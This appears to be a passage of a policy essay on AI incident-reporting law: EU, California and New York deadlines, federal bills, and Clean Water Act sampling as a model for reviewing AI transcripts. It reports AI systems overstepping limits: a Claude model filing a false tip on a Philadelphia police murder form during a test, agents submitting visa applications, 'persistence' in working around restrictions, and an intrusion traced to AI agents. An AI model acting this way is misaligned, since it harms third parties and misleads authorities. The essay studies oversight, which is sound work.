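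None of these duties has started. The EU postponed them through an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Most chatbots and coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 12 doesn't cover their transcripts. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It doesn't specify how thoroughly providers must look for incidents.

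Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, promise to monitor their models after release and to consider sources such as news reports, police reports and incident databases. They also promise to give independent evaluators access to the model, but this access does not extend to users' conversations, so the company still chooses which transcripts to read.

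### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death or injury, and deception of a developer that increases catastrophic risk. Ordinary fraud or bad medical advice would not usually qualify, however common it was.

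Large developers must also send summaries to the state of how they assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries depend on what the company knows. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report unintentionally left out the contractor platforms that had no biology filters, and a summary written at that time could have done the same.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public report incidents. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company might break this rule by reporting a made-up sampling rate for its bioweapon monitor, but probably not by doing so for its fraud monitor. Consumer or securities law might apply to the fraud monitor instead.

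New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, uses California's definition of an incident. The definition in an earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Oren Perez examines a related gap in the power to stop an AI system that is already running. He surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. American state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. Among other reforms, he proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence for a stop. Without that right, a regulator has to decide from whatever the company noticed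 and chose to send.

### When the clock starts

Incident laws set short deadlines, some of only a day or two. But these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened:

| Rule | Deadline | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
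| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred |

Suppose a faulty model causes ten serious incidents a day, and the provider can discover them only by reading random transcripts. If it reads 1% of the transcripts, it will find the first incident after about ten days on average. If it reads 0.1%, it will find the first after about 100 days, when some 1,000 incidents will have happened. In both cases, the provider still has another 15 days to report on time.

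A provider can therefore delay learning of harm by reviewing less, without missing a deadline. In the EU, an authority might argue that reviewing so little breaches the separate duty in Article 72 to monitor systematically. That would be hard to prove, because the Act sets no minimum amount of review.

A company can also know about an incident without knowing that its own model caused it. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under the Code's wording, the time limit would start only when the company connected the incident to its model.

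Anthropic faced a question of this kind about its own cybersecurity tests, all of which it stopped on July 23, the first day of its search, although some of the incidents dated from April. Casar's office asked twice whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, whether the company or its testing partner had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. If the logs existed and nobody read them, the company could have known about some of the incidents months earlier, but a letter from one representative can't compel it to answer.

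### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, falsely claiming that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

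| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police then found the tip in the site's records. It had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

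Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories, including the one the tip belongs to, sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, since no restriction blocked the model. A gap in the instructions seems a more likely cause.

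Most of the delay came before the discovery. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review of old transcripts started with cybersecurity tests in July and reached lower-risk tests, including this one, last. Reading the riskiest transcripts first was sensible, but it meant that a transcript from July was not read until late September. Novaknown relays reports that Claude agents submitted 19 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form in August. An earlier look at a few transcripts from every kind of test might have prompted Anthropic to forbid form submissions before those applications were sent.

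The other nine days are harder to justify. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police said the company had shut the test down on September 28. A company needs less certainty to stop its own test than to accuse its model of giving false evidence. Still, Anthropic could have sent the police a provisional warning within a day, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report for this reason.

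None of the incident-reporting rules in the table seems to have required Anthropic to report the tip. The tip caused no injury or damage, so it falls outside California's definition and almost certainly outside the EU's. The EU rule might have applied to a similar case in Europe if police had acted on the tip and violated an innocent person's rights.

Even if the deadlines had applied, the delay could have been lawful. The 15-day deadline, counted from discovery, would have fallen on October 13, so a report on October 7, 81 days after the event, would have been on time. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on October 1 if Anthropic had determined on September 28 that an incident had occurred. If it had reached that conclusion only at the end of its technical review, a report on October 7 might have met New York's deadline too.

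If the reporting deadline ran from the event itself, a company that found a three-month-old incident would already be late and would have a reason to keep quiet. It would be better to require every incident report to give the dates of the event, the first automated flag, the first human reading and the company's decision that it was an incident. Regulators could then see which companies repeatedly take months to notice incidents, and require them to read more.

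### Proposals in Congress

No federal law lets the US government sample AI transcripts to monitor harm. In September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves. ABC News reports that he described it as "morally binding", so it creates no legal duty. The government has used other laws to act. According to Perez, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone for several weeks.

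Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
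- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change who controls the sample, because a company couldn't end evaluators' access as it can under a voluntary agreement. But evaluators working inside the company might still see only what staff give them. To prevent this, the law would have to let evaluators choose transcripts themselves from every product, test environment and contractor platform. The pre-release approval in Schiff's bill is less relevant because it can't show what happens once millions of people use the model.

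### What a water inspector can do

A wastewater permit under the Clean Water Act sets many of the monitoring rules that AI law leaves to companies. It specifies which pollutants a plant must measure, where, how often and by what method. The samples must be representative of the discharge. If the plant tests a pollutant more often than required with an approved method, it must report the extra results too, so it can't leave out unfavorable ones as Michigan officials did in Flint.

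Water permits also start the reporting deadline when the plant becomes aware of the circumstances, giving it 24 hours to report a violation that may endanger health or the environment. But because the permit fixes the sampling schedule, the plant can't delay becoming aware by testing less.

Under section 308 of the act, government inspectors can enter a plant after showing their credentials, copy its records and take their own samples. They don't have to announce the visit. If the owner refuses to let them in, they can get a warrant.

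Section 309 makes it a crime to knowingly falsify a monitoring report or tamper with a monitoring method. A first offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the water was dirtier than the permit allowed.

Prosecutors used this provision against two managers of the sewage works in Sioux City, Iowa. Until 2015, the plant raised its chlorine levels when it was due to test for bacteria and lowered them afterwards. The tests came out clean, but on other days the plant released poorly disinfected wastewater into the Missouri River. Both managers pleaded guilty, and the former superintendent received a three-month prison sentence.

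The crime in Sioux City was making the sampled water different from the rest. The samples and laboratory results were genuine. No AI law in the first table specifically makes it an offence to run stricter filters while reviewers sample, although a company that presented the results as typical might be liable for a misleading statement.

### The case against government sampling

Privacy is the strongest reason not to copy these powers. Unlike a wastewater sample, a transcript that an inspector opens at random may contain a stranger's diagnosis or an admission of tax evasion. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to get the contents of private messages from a provider. If inspectors could read conversations for safety reasons and pass them on, the government could get around that protection. Some people would stop asking for help they need, and others would move to open-weight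 models on their own machines.

A law could limit this risk by forbidding inspectors to share what they read, except to prevent an imminent death. But a later government could repeal that restriction and keep the access, and governments that jail their critics could set up the same access without the restriction.

It would be safer to separate the power to require a sample from the power to read it. The law could oblige large providers to hold a public random draw every month and let an independent reviewer read the chosen transcripts. The government would receive only the number of harmful transcripts in each stratum. A court could order access to a particular transcript if there were evidence of a serious crime. People would have to trust the reviewer, but fewer officials would see private conversations.

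Cost matters less for the largest companies than for everyone else. At five minutes per transcript and $100 an hour, reviewing a sample of 3,000 transcripts costs $25,000, a small expense for a leading AI company. Requiring the same sample from 10,000 small deployers would cost $250 million in total each time, and many of them don't have 3,000 transcripts a month. The duty would have to depend on size and risk, which would leave some harm at small firms outside the sampling frame.

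Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the law had fined Anthropic for each one it found in July, its lawyers might reasonably have advised against the much larger second search.

The Clean Water Act deals with part of this problem by requiring regular sampling and punishing falsified results separately from pollution. An AI law could likewise reserve its harshest penalties for companies that skip the required sampling or falsify the results. The EPA's audit policy offers a model for voluntary searches beyond the required sampling. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days, fixes it and meets certain other conditions can avoid the punitive part of the fine. This reduction doesn't cover violations found through monitoring that the law already required.

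The same policy has a stricter definition of discovery than New York's "determines". Its 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. Under that test, the clock for the Philadelphia tip would probably have started on September 28, however long the technical review took. An AI law would need to adapt the definition so that a monitor's 50,000 false alarms don't each start a clock. It could start the clock when a person first reads a flagged transcript and thinks it probably shows an incident, and set a separate deadline for reading the flags.
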